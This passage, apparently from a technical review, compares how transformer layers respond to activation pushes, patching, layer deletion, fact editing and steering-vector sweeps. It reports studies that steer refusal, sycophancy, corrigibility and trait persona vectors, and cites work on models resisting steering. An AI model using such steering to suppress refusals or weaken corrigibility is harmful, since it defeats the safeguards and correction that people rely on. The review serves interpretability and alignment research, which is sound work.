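These calculations assume that the response grows smoothly with the size of the push, but in early layers it often doesn't. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) took the last token's activation after the first block of GPT-2 Small and gradually rotated it in a random direction, keeping its length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, by which point the activation had moved by 68% of its own length. This flat stretch, called an activation plateau, did not appear when they started from an artificial activation drawn at random with realistic averages and correlations. The model tolerates noise around the activations it actually produces.

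Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt, $A$ and $B$, and ran the first prompt again with a mixture of the two in its place. With $F$ standing for the rest of the network up to the final activation, they measured

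$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A))\|$$

at 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For the pair ending in "very" and "in", the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to that of the second. For similar endings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed at a nearly steady rate. The researchers conclude that the space of activations contains stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and that the two clouds probably lie in the same one. They divided each curve by its final value, though, so the shape does not reveal how much the output changed in total.

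They then repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, while in untrained models the curves were close to straight. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The depth of the intervention affects the result. In Qwen2-1.5B, which has 28 layers, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother curve after layer 7 than after layer 1, although a clear jump remained. In GPT-2 Large, each further layer flattens the plateaus and sharpens the boundary between them, so an interpolation that starts earlier produces flatter plateaus. Over the same number of layers, earlier layers sharpen the boundary more than later ones do. The MLP blocks account for most of this: holding their outputs constant during the interpolation removes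 the plateaus, whereas holding the attention outputs constant changes the curves only slightly. A version of the model without layer normalisation has almost the same plateaus.

The ranking of layers may therefore reverse as the push grows. A Jacobian at an early layer measures the slope on the plateau, which can be close to zero in most directions, while a longer push crosses the boundary and changes the prediction. At later layers, fewer layers remain to flatten the response, so the effect is closer to proportional to the size of the push. Plateaus could explain why King and colleagues' small pushes had negligible effects in early layers, although they did not test larger ones. A more informative measurement would use several sizes at each layer, or find the size that produces a fixed change in the output. Heimersheim and Mendel took the second approach in part of their work, recording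 the angle at which the KL divergence passed 0.5.

### Random, contrastive and learned directions

Even "a random direction" can mean different things, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others. A vector drawn with no preferred direction lies mostly where activations hardly vary, while one drawn with the same averages and correlations as real activations lies mostly where they vary a lot. In Heimersheim and Mendel's tests, the vectors with no preferred direction had much less effect. Pushes towards other real activations seemed to have more effect than either kind of random vector, but in September 2024 Heimersheim became less confident in that result because further work suggested that a poor baseline might explain much of the difference.

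A contrastive direction, the difference between two average activations, can have a much stronger effect than a random direction. In early layers of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, pushes from English towards Mandarin leave the plateau at much smaller angles than random pushes do. Directions learned by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation into a few active features, mostly behave like random ones. So a layer that appears insensitive when tested with random or learned directions may still respond strongly to a contrastive one.

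*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) controlled for size in GPT-2 Small by giving every noise vector at a layer the same length, a fixed fraction of the average activation length there (87.3 at layer 6). It compared noise in a subspace chosen for its link to the model's behaviour with noise in a subspace linked to the input's identity. At layer 11, the first kind produced up to 3.1 times as much KL divergence as the second. This difference within one layer is as large as many differences between layers, so anyone who compares layers without holding the type of direction fixed could mistake an effect of direction for an effect of layer.

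### Curvature by layer: the steering Hessian

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this unevenness at three depths in each of three models. They chose a token that would begin the desired kind of response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as the negative log-probability of that token after adding a steering vector $v$. Their steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss $L$ with respect to the vector:

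$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v).$$

The eigenvalues of the Hessian give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Where the curvature is large, a small change to the steering vector can sharply alter its effect.

The Hessian has a close connection with the Jacobian. For a steering strength of 1, its main term is the average over inputs of

$$J_\ell^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J_\ell,$$

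where $p$ contains the next-token probabilities. For a small extra push, half of this same quadratic form gives the KL divergence. The main term therefore measures how strongly each direction disturbs the model's predictions in general, as well as how it affects the chosen token.

Azizi and colleagues report the condition number, which here is the largest absolute eigenvalue divided by the smallest. It would be 1 if the loss curved equally in all directions. Layer numbers are in brackets. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and the Llama and Mistral models have 32.

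| Model and task | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sentiment | 63 (7) | 50 (14) | 70 (21) |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 181 (10) | 71 (14) | 250 (16) |
| Qwen, toxicity | 51 (10) | 148 (16) | 51 (22) |
| Qwen, refusal | 673 (10) | 182 (16) | 143 (20) |
| Llama, sentiment | 94 (8) | 58 (16) | 1,279 (24) |
| Llama, sycophancy | 765 (10) | 372 (14) | 3,727 (16) |
| Llama, toxicity | 504 (10) | 196 (12) | 88 (20) |
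| Llama, refusal | 1,990 (10) | 647 (16) | 462 (20) |
| Mistral, sentiment | 465 (8) | 75 (15) | 880 (21) |
| Mistral, sycophancy | 218 (19) | 220 (20) | 121 (21) |
| Mistral, toxicity | 1,242 (8) | 358 (15) | 450 (21) |
| Mistral, refusal | 300 (8) | 253 (10) | 320 (12) |

The middle column has the lowest condition number in seven of the twelve rows: sentiment in all three models, sycophancy in Qwen and Llama, and toxicity and refusal in Mistral. The late layer is better conditioned than the middle layer for toxicity and refusal in Llama, refusal in Qwen, and sycophancy in Mistral. For toxicity in Qwen, the middle layer is the worst conditioned of the three.

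Even the seven wins are weaker evidence for the middle than they look, partly because the column headings cover different depths in different rows. For sycophancy in Mistral, "early", "middle" and "late" are three consecutive layers. Layer 16 of Llama counts as middle for sentiment and refusal but as late for sycophancy. Its condition number is 58 for sentiment, 647 for refusal and 3,727 for sycophancy, so changing only the task can change the condition number by a factor of 64, more than changing the depth does in any row.

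The estimates are also imprecise. The researchers approximated the eigenvalues with an iterative method, using 12 prompts for each task. For refusal at layer 10 of Qwen, the condition number rose from 766 at 20 iterations to 1,488 at 80, because longer runs found smaller eigenvalues. The table lists 673 for the same layer at 40 iterations, which is below that range. If the settings can change a result by a factor of two, the difference between 253 and 300 means little. Only three of the middle column's seven wins exceed a factor of two: sycophancy in Qwen and Llama, and sentiment in Mistral.

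A condition number also doesn't measure the size of the response. If activations at one layer were ten times as long and we rescaled every push to match, all the eigenvalues would change by the same factor and their ratio would stay the same. The measure therefore avoids the normalisation problem, but a well-conditioned layer can be very sensitive or hardly sensitive at all. Good conditioning makes a vector's effect depend less on its exact direction, which is useful for steering.

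### What a claim about sensitivity has to report

Researchers who claim that one layer is more sensitive than another need to report the direction in which they pushed each layer, how they built that direction, the sizes of push they tested, and the quantity they used to match those sizes across layers. They also need to report the token positions and the output metric, because either can favour one depth over another.

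A layer's measured sensitivity depends on which token positions the test changes, because a change to an earlier token can affect the next prediction only through attention. After the final layer there is no attention left, so changing any token but the last has no effect on that prediction. The same change at a middle layer can have a large effect. A test that adds a vector to every position therefore gives earlier layers more routes to the output than a test that changes only the last token.

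Checking only whether the most likely token changes can miss considerable shifts in the probabilities, while the distance between final activations includes changes that barely affect the probabilities. KL divergence captures any shift in the next-token probabilities but does not show whether the shift is useful or harmful.

A complete claim, again with invented numbers, might read: "We took the difference between average activations for polite and rude text, scaled it to 10% of each layer's average activation length, and added it at the last prompt token. The mean KL divergence of the next-token probabilities was 0.20 at layer 16 and 0.05 at layer 28. It was also higher at layer 16 when we scaled the difference to 5% and 20%."

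## Corrupting, restoring and removing layers

Besides adding a vector to a layer, researchers corrupt the input and follow the damage through the network, restore clean activations, or remove whole layers. The results seem to conflict, but much of this is because the experiments changed different tokens and counted different things as a recovery. Restoring clean activations helps most in early layers in one experiment and in late layers in another, and models often work well with a middle layer removed.

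### How noise in the text spreads

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, by Nathan Labiosa and colleagues, covers corruption, restoration and repair in the same set of models. The researchers corrupted problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school-level maths word problems, with typos, scanning errors, altered spacing, swapped capitals, speech-like substitutions and homophones. At each layer they averaged the activations over the prompt, once for the clean text and once for the noisy text, and computed

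$$D_\ell = 1 - \cos(\bar h_\ell^{\text{clean}}, \bar h_\ell^{\text{noisy}}),$$

which is zero when the two averages point the same way.

They found two patterns. In Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B, divergence started large and fell by between a fifth and three fifths by the last layer, which they call "spike-and-suppress". In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth, which they call "late accumulation". The only exception to late accumulation in these models was homophones, which lost 35 to 40% of their initial divergence. Late accumulation was stronger in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third at 1.5 billion parameters, and 4.1 times at 14 billion.

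A model's activations can diverge a lot without producing many wrong answers. With three further kinds of typing error, the averaged activation at the final layer rotated by about 24 degrees in Llama-3-8B and about 11 degrees in Phi-3.5. Yet of the problems each model had solved when the text had no typing errors, Llama-3-8B still solved 87 to 90% and Phi-3.5 only 60 to 72%.

Which kind of noise appears most disruptive can also depend on the measure. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models on corrupted encyclopaedia text. When 30% of the text given to GPT-2 was altered, typos changed the model's continuation more than random token substitutions did (0.80 compared with 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), but substitutions raised the loss more (from 3.9 to 8.6, compared with 7.2 for typos). Heavy typing noise lowered the estimated dimension of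 the activations in early layers, while token substitution produced the largest increase in dimension. Tokens chosen to do the most harm raised the loss to 11.0, compared with 8.5 for random tokens at the same positions.

### Putting clean activations back

Labiosa and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in clean form but failed in noisy form. They patched one layer's clean activations into the noisy run and counted how many answers became correct.

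To check the method, the researchers replaced the activations at every layer, which should restore nearly every answer. This restored all of them in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but no more than 67% in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the researchers treat the results for those three as exploratory. A likely cause is that typos change how a text splits into tokens, so positions in the two prompts no longer correspond. Chan and colleagues avoided this by patching only after token substitutions and shuffles, which don't change the number of tokens.

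Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5. In Llama-3-8B it peaked at layer 1 and remained useful up to layer 8. The 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B also passed the check, at 85%, and its middle layers did much better. Patches in the early third of its layers recovered 73% of the failures, compared with 71% in the middle third and 42% in the late third. The best single layer was 23, almost exactly halfway. But random activations also recovered 20.5% in that model, so part of the effect does not come from the clean content.

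Early patches have an advantage when answers are long because each new token attends to the prompt at every layer. If the patch covers the whole prompt, inserting clean activations after layer 3 corrects what all the later layers attend to. Inserting them after layer 25 leaves the first 25 layers attending to the noisy version for the whole answer.

Across layers, the rank correlation between divergence and patching recovery was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B, so the layers that the noise changed most were generally not those where restoration helped most. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because neighbouring layers give similar readings and the researchers estimate that each curve is worth only three to five independent observations. With four, a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve. The negative correlation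 is unsurprising in Llama-3-8B, where divergence grows with depth and the benefit of patching fades. It is more surprising in Phi-3.5, because the researchers describe divergence there as largest in the early layers, where patching also works best. That description would be consistent with the negative correlation if the high divergence is confined to the very start of the network.

### Adapters in five-layer windows

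Patching requires the clean text, which isn't available when a real user makes a typo. Labiosa and colleagues therefore trained small adapters to correct for the noise. They placed each adapter in a window of about five layers and trained it on noisy problems with clean solutions as targets. The table shows the change in accuracy on noisy problems, in percentage points relative to no adapter, averaged over the six kinds of noise and three training runs. Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B have 32 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, numbered from 0.

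| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | not tested | −7.8 |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

The adapters mostly made the models worse at the task they were meant to improve. The worst windows were at relative depths of roughly 0.3 to 0.45. The researchers later retrained the adapters, which filled the gap in the Llama-3-8B column with a loss of 12.2 points at layers 10 to 14. The deepest windows did the least harm but hardly helped, and Qwen's gain of 0.3 became a loss of 0.3 after retraining.

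These results are evidence against the middle layers being a safe place for this kind of change. They are weaker evidence against King and colleagues, whose curvature penalty acted deeper, at the equivalent of about layers 19 to 21 in a 32-layer model, where the losses in the table shrink from clear to almost none.

Labiosa and colleagues advise against putting adapters in the layers that divergence or patching identifies, and recommend the deepest window by default. The table supports that default, but patching did not reliably identify the worst window. In Phi-3.5 it identified layers 1 to 8, where adapters lost about a point, while adapters in layers 10 to 14 lost 5.3. Two other measures, based on the rank of each layer's attention weights and the size of their gradients, were even less reliable. Before running the sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers recorded these measures' prediction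 that layers 8 to 11 would be the best window, but that window turned out to be the worst.

### Cascade disruption

Labiosa and colleagues propose cascade disruption as the explanation. A patch supplies the exact activation that a particular prompt needs, whereas an adapter applies a learned correction to every input, including clean ones. All the layers after the adapter then receive activations that differ from those they received in training. An early adapter has more layers after it, so it can disrupt more computation that was working.

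They tested this by comparing adapted and original models on clean problems. The activations were identical before the window and differed at every layer after it, and the total difference was largest for the earliest windows. More disruption went with lower accuracy in all four models they checked, with rank correlations between −0.43 and −0.66. However, six windows per model are too few for any of these correlations to be significant alone.

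The mechanism is plausible but doesn't explain the whole table. A total over all later layers tends to be larger for an early window simply because it includes more layers. If disruption alone determined the damage, layers 0 to 4 should be the worst place for an adapter, but Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.6 points with one there, compared with 7.8 at layers 8 to 11.

The training settings may have caused some of the harm. Every Mistral window lost between 4 and 19 points, but one adapter gained 0.1 points when the researchers retrained it at a fifth of the learning rate. They therefore excluded Mistral from their conclusions. The sweep used the same learning rate for all the models, so it would be useful to know how the other models' results change at a lower one.

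The effect almost vanished on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Phi-3.5 lost 1.8 points with an adapter at layers 10 to 14, but an adapter in any other window of Phi-3.5, or in any window of Qwen2.5-7B, changed the score by at most 0.4 points. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that small disruptions compound as a model writes out a long solution, whereas a multiple-choice answer takes a single token. Another possibility is that training changed how the models write out solutions. That would also leave multiple choice mostly unaffected, and it could explain why adapters in all layers cut accuracy on clean maths problems by 8 to 14 points.

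An earlier version of the test also produced a false success because it stopped the models after 100 tokens and scored unfinished solutions as empty, which favored any adapter that shortened answers. Under that limit, an adapter at layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, trained with an extra term to keep activations stable, seemed to raise the score by 7.3 points, but with a limit of 512 tokens the same adapter lowered it by 3.5 points.

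Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, seem to contradict the advice against early layers. They changed names or number formats in GSM8K problems, and patching recovered 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Guided by these results, they fine-tuned only layers 3 to 5 of Llama-3-8B, which repaired 25 of 222 failures (11.3%). But they didn't count problems that the model newly got wrong, so its overall accuracy could still have fallen. The figures of Labiosa and colleagues include such losses.

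Han and colleagues also tried setting the output of one layer's MLP block to zero. Doing this in at least one layer gave the right answer in 46 of the 60 Llama-3-8B failures and 29 of the 60 Qwen2.5-7B failures. In Llama-3-8B, an average of about five layers worked per problem. If deleting any one of several components fixes an answer, a successful patch at one layer is weak evidence that the fault was there.

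### Cancelling the difference between two prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that restoration works better at deeper layers. They gave a model the same multiple-choice question in two differently worded templates and measured the gap between the two log-probabilities of the correct answer. Then they reran the first prompt, replacing one layer's activation with the activation from the same layer on the second prompt. In Qwen1.5-4B, on a set of science questions, the average gap was 2.49 without patching. It fell to 1.66 when they patched a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. In all eleven models and four datasets, the gap shrank at every depth, and more so at deeper layers.

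The gap has to reach zero by the end, because replacing the last token's activation after the final layer makes the outputs identical, but how fast it falls is informative. Halfway through the network, the activation that Liu and Chu replaced already accounts for 57% of the gap. A gap remains at three quarters of the depth, so the later layers must still be using differences from elsewhere in the prompt.

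This also makes the result compatible with the early-layer recovery in Llama-3-8B. Liu and Chu measured only a single next token, so a replacement at a late layer can miss little. A worked maths solution has many tokens, and all of them draw on the prompt.

Liu and Chu attribute prompt sensitivity to a growing distance between the activations of two prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, this distance rose from nearly zero to about 70 across the layers, while the gradient of the answer's log-probability fell. They contrast this with an image classifier, in whose middle stages the activations of images of the same class move closer together. But they rescaled the classifier's activations to unit length before measuring, which limits those distances to at most 2. The distance of 70 is therefore on a different scale, and some of its growth may come from activations getting longer with depth.

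In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested how far into Llama 3.1 8B the earlier tokens of a prompt still affect the answer. They replaced one token's activation with an average activation from the same layer, which erases what is specific to that token. On an arithmetic problem, erasing any of the tokens changed the answer's probabilities until about the middle of the network, and had little effect after that. On a question that required two facts, the boundary was less clear. Editing an earlier token's activation is therefore probably more likely to change the answer before the middle of the network.

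### Deleting and swapping layers

Skipping a layer is also a perturbation of the kind described earlier. If layer $\ell$ adds an update $u_\ell$ to the residual stream, then skipping it is the same as adding

$$\delta = -u_\ell$$

just after it. The researcher chooses neither the direction nor the length of this push, because the layer's own output fixes both.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models in turn, and in a separate test swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They ran the altered models on a million tokens of text without retraining. Except when the change was at the ends of the network, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers kept more. Removing or moving the first layer left the model almost unable to predict the next token, and swapping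 the last two layers did the same in Pythia. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one.

Lad and colleagues suggest that models tolerate the loss of a layer partly because of the residual stream. A skipped layer does not block the path to the output, and training may build many short routes through the network that partly duplicate each other. They also suspect that GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia because its training included dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Each layer of a 48-layer model is also a small part of the total, so a model that survives the loss of any one layer may not survive the loss of ten.

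*No Free Swap* tested all 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium by copying the weights of one layer into the place of another. This changed the output by a KL divergence below 0.1 for neighbouring layers away from the two ends of the network, but by 2.6 for the first pair. The most interchangeable layers were 4 to 8, which are nearer the start than the middle. Copying disrupted the larger Qwen3-8B far more, with an average divergence of 1.13 over neighbouring pairs. In that model, removing layer 7, which looked most redundant based on the similarity of activations, raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%. Removing layer 17, which was chosen by testing the effect of exchanging layers, raised it by only 2.5%.

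Csordás and colleagues looked at what a missing layer does to the layers after it. They skipped layer $s$ in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured the relative change in the update of each later layer $\ell$,

$$\frac{\|u_\ell - \bar u_\ell\|}{\|u_\ell\|},$$

where $\bar u_\ell$ is the update with layer $s$ missing. A value of 0.5 means that the update changed by half its own length. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later updates considerably, and skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The second-half layers still mattered for the token the model was about to predict. But when the researchers skipped them only at earlier positions, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed, except for a few layers at the very top.

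Updates also get smaller relative to the residual stream at about the halfway point. In most of the first half they tend to point against what the stream already holds, which removes information, and in the second half they tend to reinforce it. Csordás and colleagues infer that the first half gathers and combines information while the second half refines the current prediction. Their main measurements used ten maths problems, so the exact boundary may differ on other text.

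### Why a removable layer can still be easy to steer

A model can lose a middle layer with little harm and yet respond strongly to a vector added at the same point, because deletion removes only what that one layer wrote. The activation still carries everything the earlier layers wrote, and the later layers still read it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an activation after a middle layer has length 100 and the layer's own update has length 8. Deleting the layer changes the activation by 8% of its length, in a direction that may matter little for the current text or that other layers may partly duplicate. A researcher can point a steering vector of the same length in one of the few directions to which the later layers respond strongly. They can also make the vector three times as long or add it at every token.

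Deleting the first layer is disastrous because every later layer depends on its output, but that doesn't make it a good place to steer. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work in which interventions on sentiment, truth and simple tasks were most effective after the first few layers and before about halfway, a range where deleting a layer does little harm.

Robustness to deletion could even make a layer harder to steer, because whatever compensates for a missing update might also counteract an added one. Deletion tests therefore cannot rank layers for steering, although they can show that a layer is dispensable. The finding that first-half layers affect later tokens is more useful, because it means an early or middle intervention has more ways to spread through the text.

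### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers often use restoration to choose where to intervene. They find the layer where clean activations bring back a fact, then change the weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added noise to the embeddings of "Paris" so that the model no longer answered "France". They then restored the clean MLP outputs in a window of five layers and recorded how much of the original probability returned. Separately, they used ROME, an editing method that alters the weights of one MLP block, to make the model give a false answer. They repeated the edit at different layers and checked whether it worked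 better at the layers where tracing had located the fact.

Tracing results did not predict editing success. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised that only to 94.8%.

The 94.7% should be read with caution, because much of it must come from ROME's poor result at layer 28, the last layer tested. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer, which left little variation among them to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, where there was more room for differences. Across all their combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

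They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, so many layers could hold a fact even though only some do. They saw a problem with this idea, because they understood that rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage. But Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate swapping neighbouring middle layers, which makes the idea somewhat more plausible.

Tracing scores do sometimes match editing success. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. These correlations compare layer averages, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing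 could therefore help to find a generally good region in some models without showing where to edit a particular fact.

The same gap appears when researchers steer activations instead of editing weights. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but otherwise calculated correctly. In five models and two kinds of maths problem, most of these signs were decided in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting a direction associated with the minus sign reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B on integration problems, but across all the models and tasks the success rate ranged from 4% to 93%. It was lowest in Phi-4, where about 15 layers contributed to the sign and the model's preference for it was much stronger. At the same strength, the subtraction also made correct minus signs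 wrong.

Attempts to base a general rule for intervention on location have had limited success. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained models on human corrections to failed tasks. In a Qwen model, training only layers 24 to 31, where causal tests had located the failures, came close to the result of ordinary fine-tuning with about a fifth as many trainable weights. The paper then proposed a rule for predicting when such local training would be worthwhile, based on the depth of the causal peak, but the rule failed on other model families.

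Trying a weak version of the intervention seems to be a better guide. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared several kinds of evidence for predicting whether steering at a given layer would change a target fact without damaging related facts or general abilities. Knowing where the model represented the fact added little. The effect of weak steering best predicted the effect of stronger steering.

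## Adding a steering vector at different depths

Deleting a layer or restoring a clean activation shows what a network depends on at that depth. Adding a steering vector at each layer in turn directly tests whether a researcher can push the model towards a chosen behaviour from that layer. The advice to steer in the middle layers comes largely from such sweeps, and so do some clear exceptions to it.

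### From contrasting examples to a vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out what became a popular recipe. They collected multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One question, for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They wrote out each question twice, ending once with the letter of each answer, and saved the activation at that letter. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference,

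$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(p_i, c_i^{+}) - h_\ell(p_i, c_i^{-})\right],$$

where $p_i$ is a question, $c_i^{+}$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, $c_i^{-}$ is the other letter and $N$ is the number of questions. This equals the mean of the first group of activations minus the mean of the second, hence the name "difference of means".

Suppose activations have two coordinates and there are two questions. For the first, the activations are (3,1) for the desired answer and (1,2) for the other, a difference of (2,−1). For the second, they are (5,4) and (2,3), a difference of (3,1). The steering vector is the average of the two differences, (2.5,0). Its second coordinate is zero because the differences in that coordinate were equal and opposite. In the same way, the difference between the letters A and B cancels if each letter stands for the desired answer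 equally often.

Adding $v_\ell$ once to every activation in the second group would make that group's average equal to the first group's. A multiplier of 1 therefore has a natural meaning at every layer, even though the vectors differ in length.

The contrast can come from other sources. *Steering Awareness* (2025) subtracts the average activation for 152 neutral words from the activation for a prompt that asks about a concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) combines five pairs of opposing prompts with 100 questions, which gives 500 differences per concept at each layer. It averages the activations over the model's whole response.

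### The sweep behind the middle-layer habit

Panickssery and colleagues built a separate vector at every layer in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B for each of seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They added one vector at a time, with multipliers of 1 and −1, and measured how much the probability of the desired answer changed on 50 new questions per behaviour. In the 32-layer 7B model, the effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours, a relative depth of about 0.41. In the 40-layer 13B model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15, at 0.35 to 0.38.

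At layer 13 of the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The probability of the sycophantic answer changed much less, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the sycophancy vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

The sweep used the same multiplier at every layer and did not score fluency, since the model only had to choose a letter. In separate tests with free-form answers, larger multipliers made the text worse. The researchers acknowledge that the constant multiplier could have skewed their choice of layer, because different layers may need different strengths.

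Steering at early layers may also have worked less well because the vectors taken from them were poor. In plots of the activations, the two behaviours separated only from about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation was absent at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. A vector taken from layer 5 may therefore contain little about refusal, in which case it would fail even if layer 5 responded well to a better vector.

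They also added the vector from layer 13 at other layers, and the results support this reading. The vector still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Part of the advantage at earlier layers may arise because activations are usually smaller there, which makes the same vector relatively stronger. The later drop is harder to explain this way. If activations grew by 4.5% per layer, as they do in GPT-2 XL, the vector's relative size would fall by only 16% between layers 13 and 17. So the rise before the peak is probably due in large part to which layers the vectors came from, while the fall after it reflects how the network responds.

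Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, swept every layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B models for refusal and again found the peak at about 0.4 of the depth. They too used a fixed multiplier and scored only multiple-choice answers. The peak effect $y$ shrank as the models grew, and they summarised the decline as

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}.$$

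If $x$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, the curve gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the next and 0.08 for the largest. But the curve has three constants fitted to only three models, so the close fit is weak evidence that its shape is right.

Later papers each used one depth for their main experiments, though not always the same one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steered at layer 40 so that half the network could still act on the change. *Steering Awareness* steered about two thirds of the way through, citing earlier work. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tried layers 22 and 34 of Gemma-2-27B and kept layer 22 because the model resisted steering more often there. That paper studied resistance, so layer 22 is not necessarily the best layer for changing behaviour.

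### Sweeps that support the middle

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) derived a steering vector by comparing two models rather than two answers. They fine-tuned models on narrow material, such as documents with false advice about baking cakes. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they scaled up this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model answered unrelated requests with text resembling its fine-tuning material.

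One study compared steering at relative depths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Steering worked best at 0.5, as measured by the similarity between the steered text and the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose the strength much more carefully than by using a constant multiplier. They scaled the vector to the average activation length at the layer, then searched for the largest multiplier at which a second model judged at least eight out of ten answers coherent. They averaged the results of searches on three prompts. Each layer was therefore steered about as strongly as possible while keeping most answers coherent.

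Testing only four depths locates the peak roughly. Neighbouring test points are seven layers apart in the 28-layer Qwen model and four apart in the 16-layer Llama model, so the true peak could easily be at a depth of 0.4 or 0.6. The last test point was also at a disadvantage, because a constant vector added after the final layer pushes the scores towards much the same words at every token, and no later layer can fit those words into a sentence.

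Chen and colleagues (2025) derived persona vectors in larger models by comparing activations under instructions that encourage a character trait with activations under instructions that discourage it. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists the layers where Chen and colleagues found single-layer steering most effective. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 16 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, it was layer 20 for evil and sycophancy (0.71 of the model's depth) and layer 16 for hallucination (0.57). Two of the three Qwen choices therefore fall in the last third of the model. The list doesn't include the steering strengths used or the scores at other layers, so the chosen layers could be much better than the others or only trivially better.

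Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how far an instruction in the prompt moves the activations at each layer. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the steering layer was either the last layer that contributed much to this shift or the one right after it. A vector may work well at the layer where the model finishes forming its own version of the trait. Three of the nine combinations use Llama-3.2-3B, though. Chen and colleagues did not test that model, and Heyman and Vandeputte chose layer 16 for it themselves.

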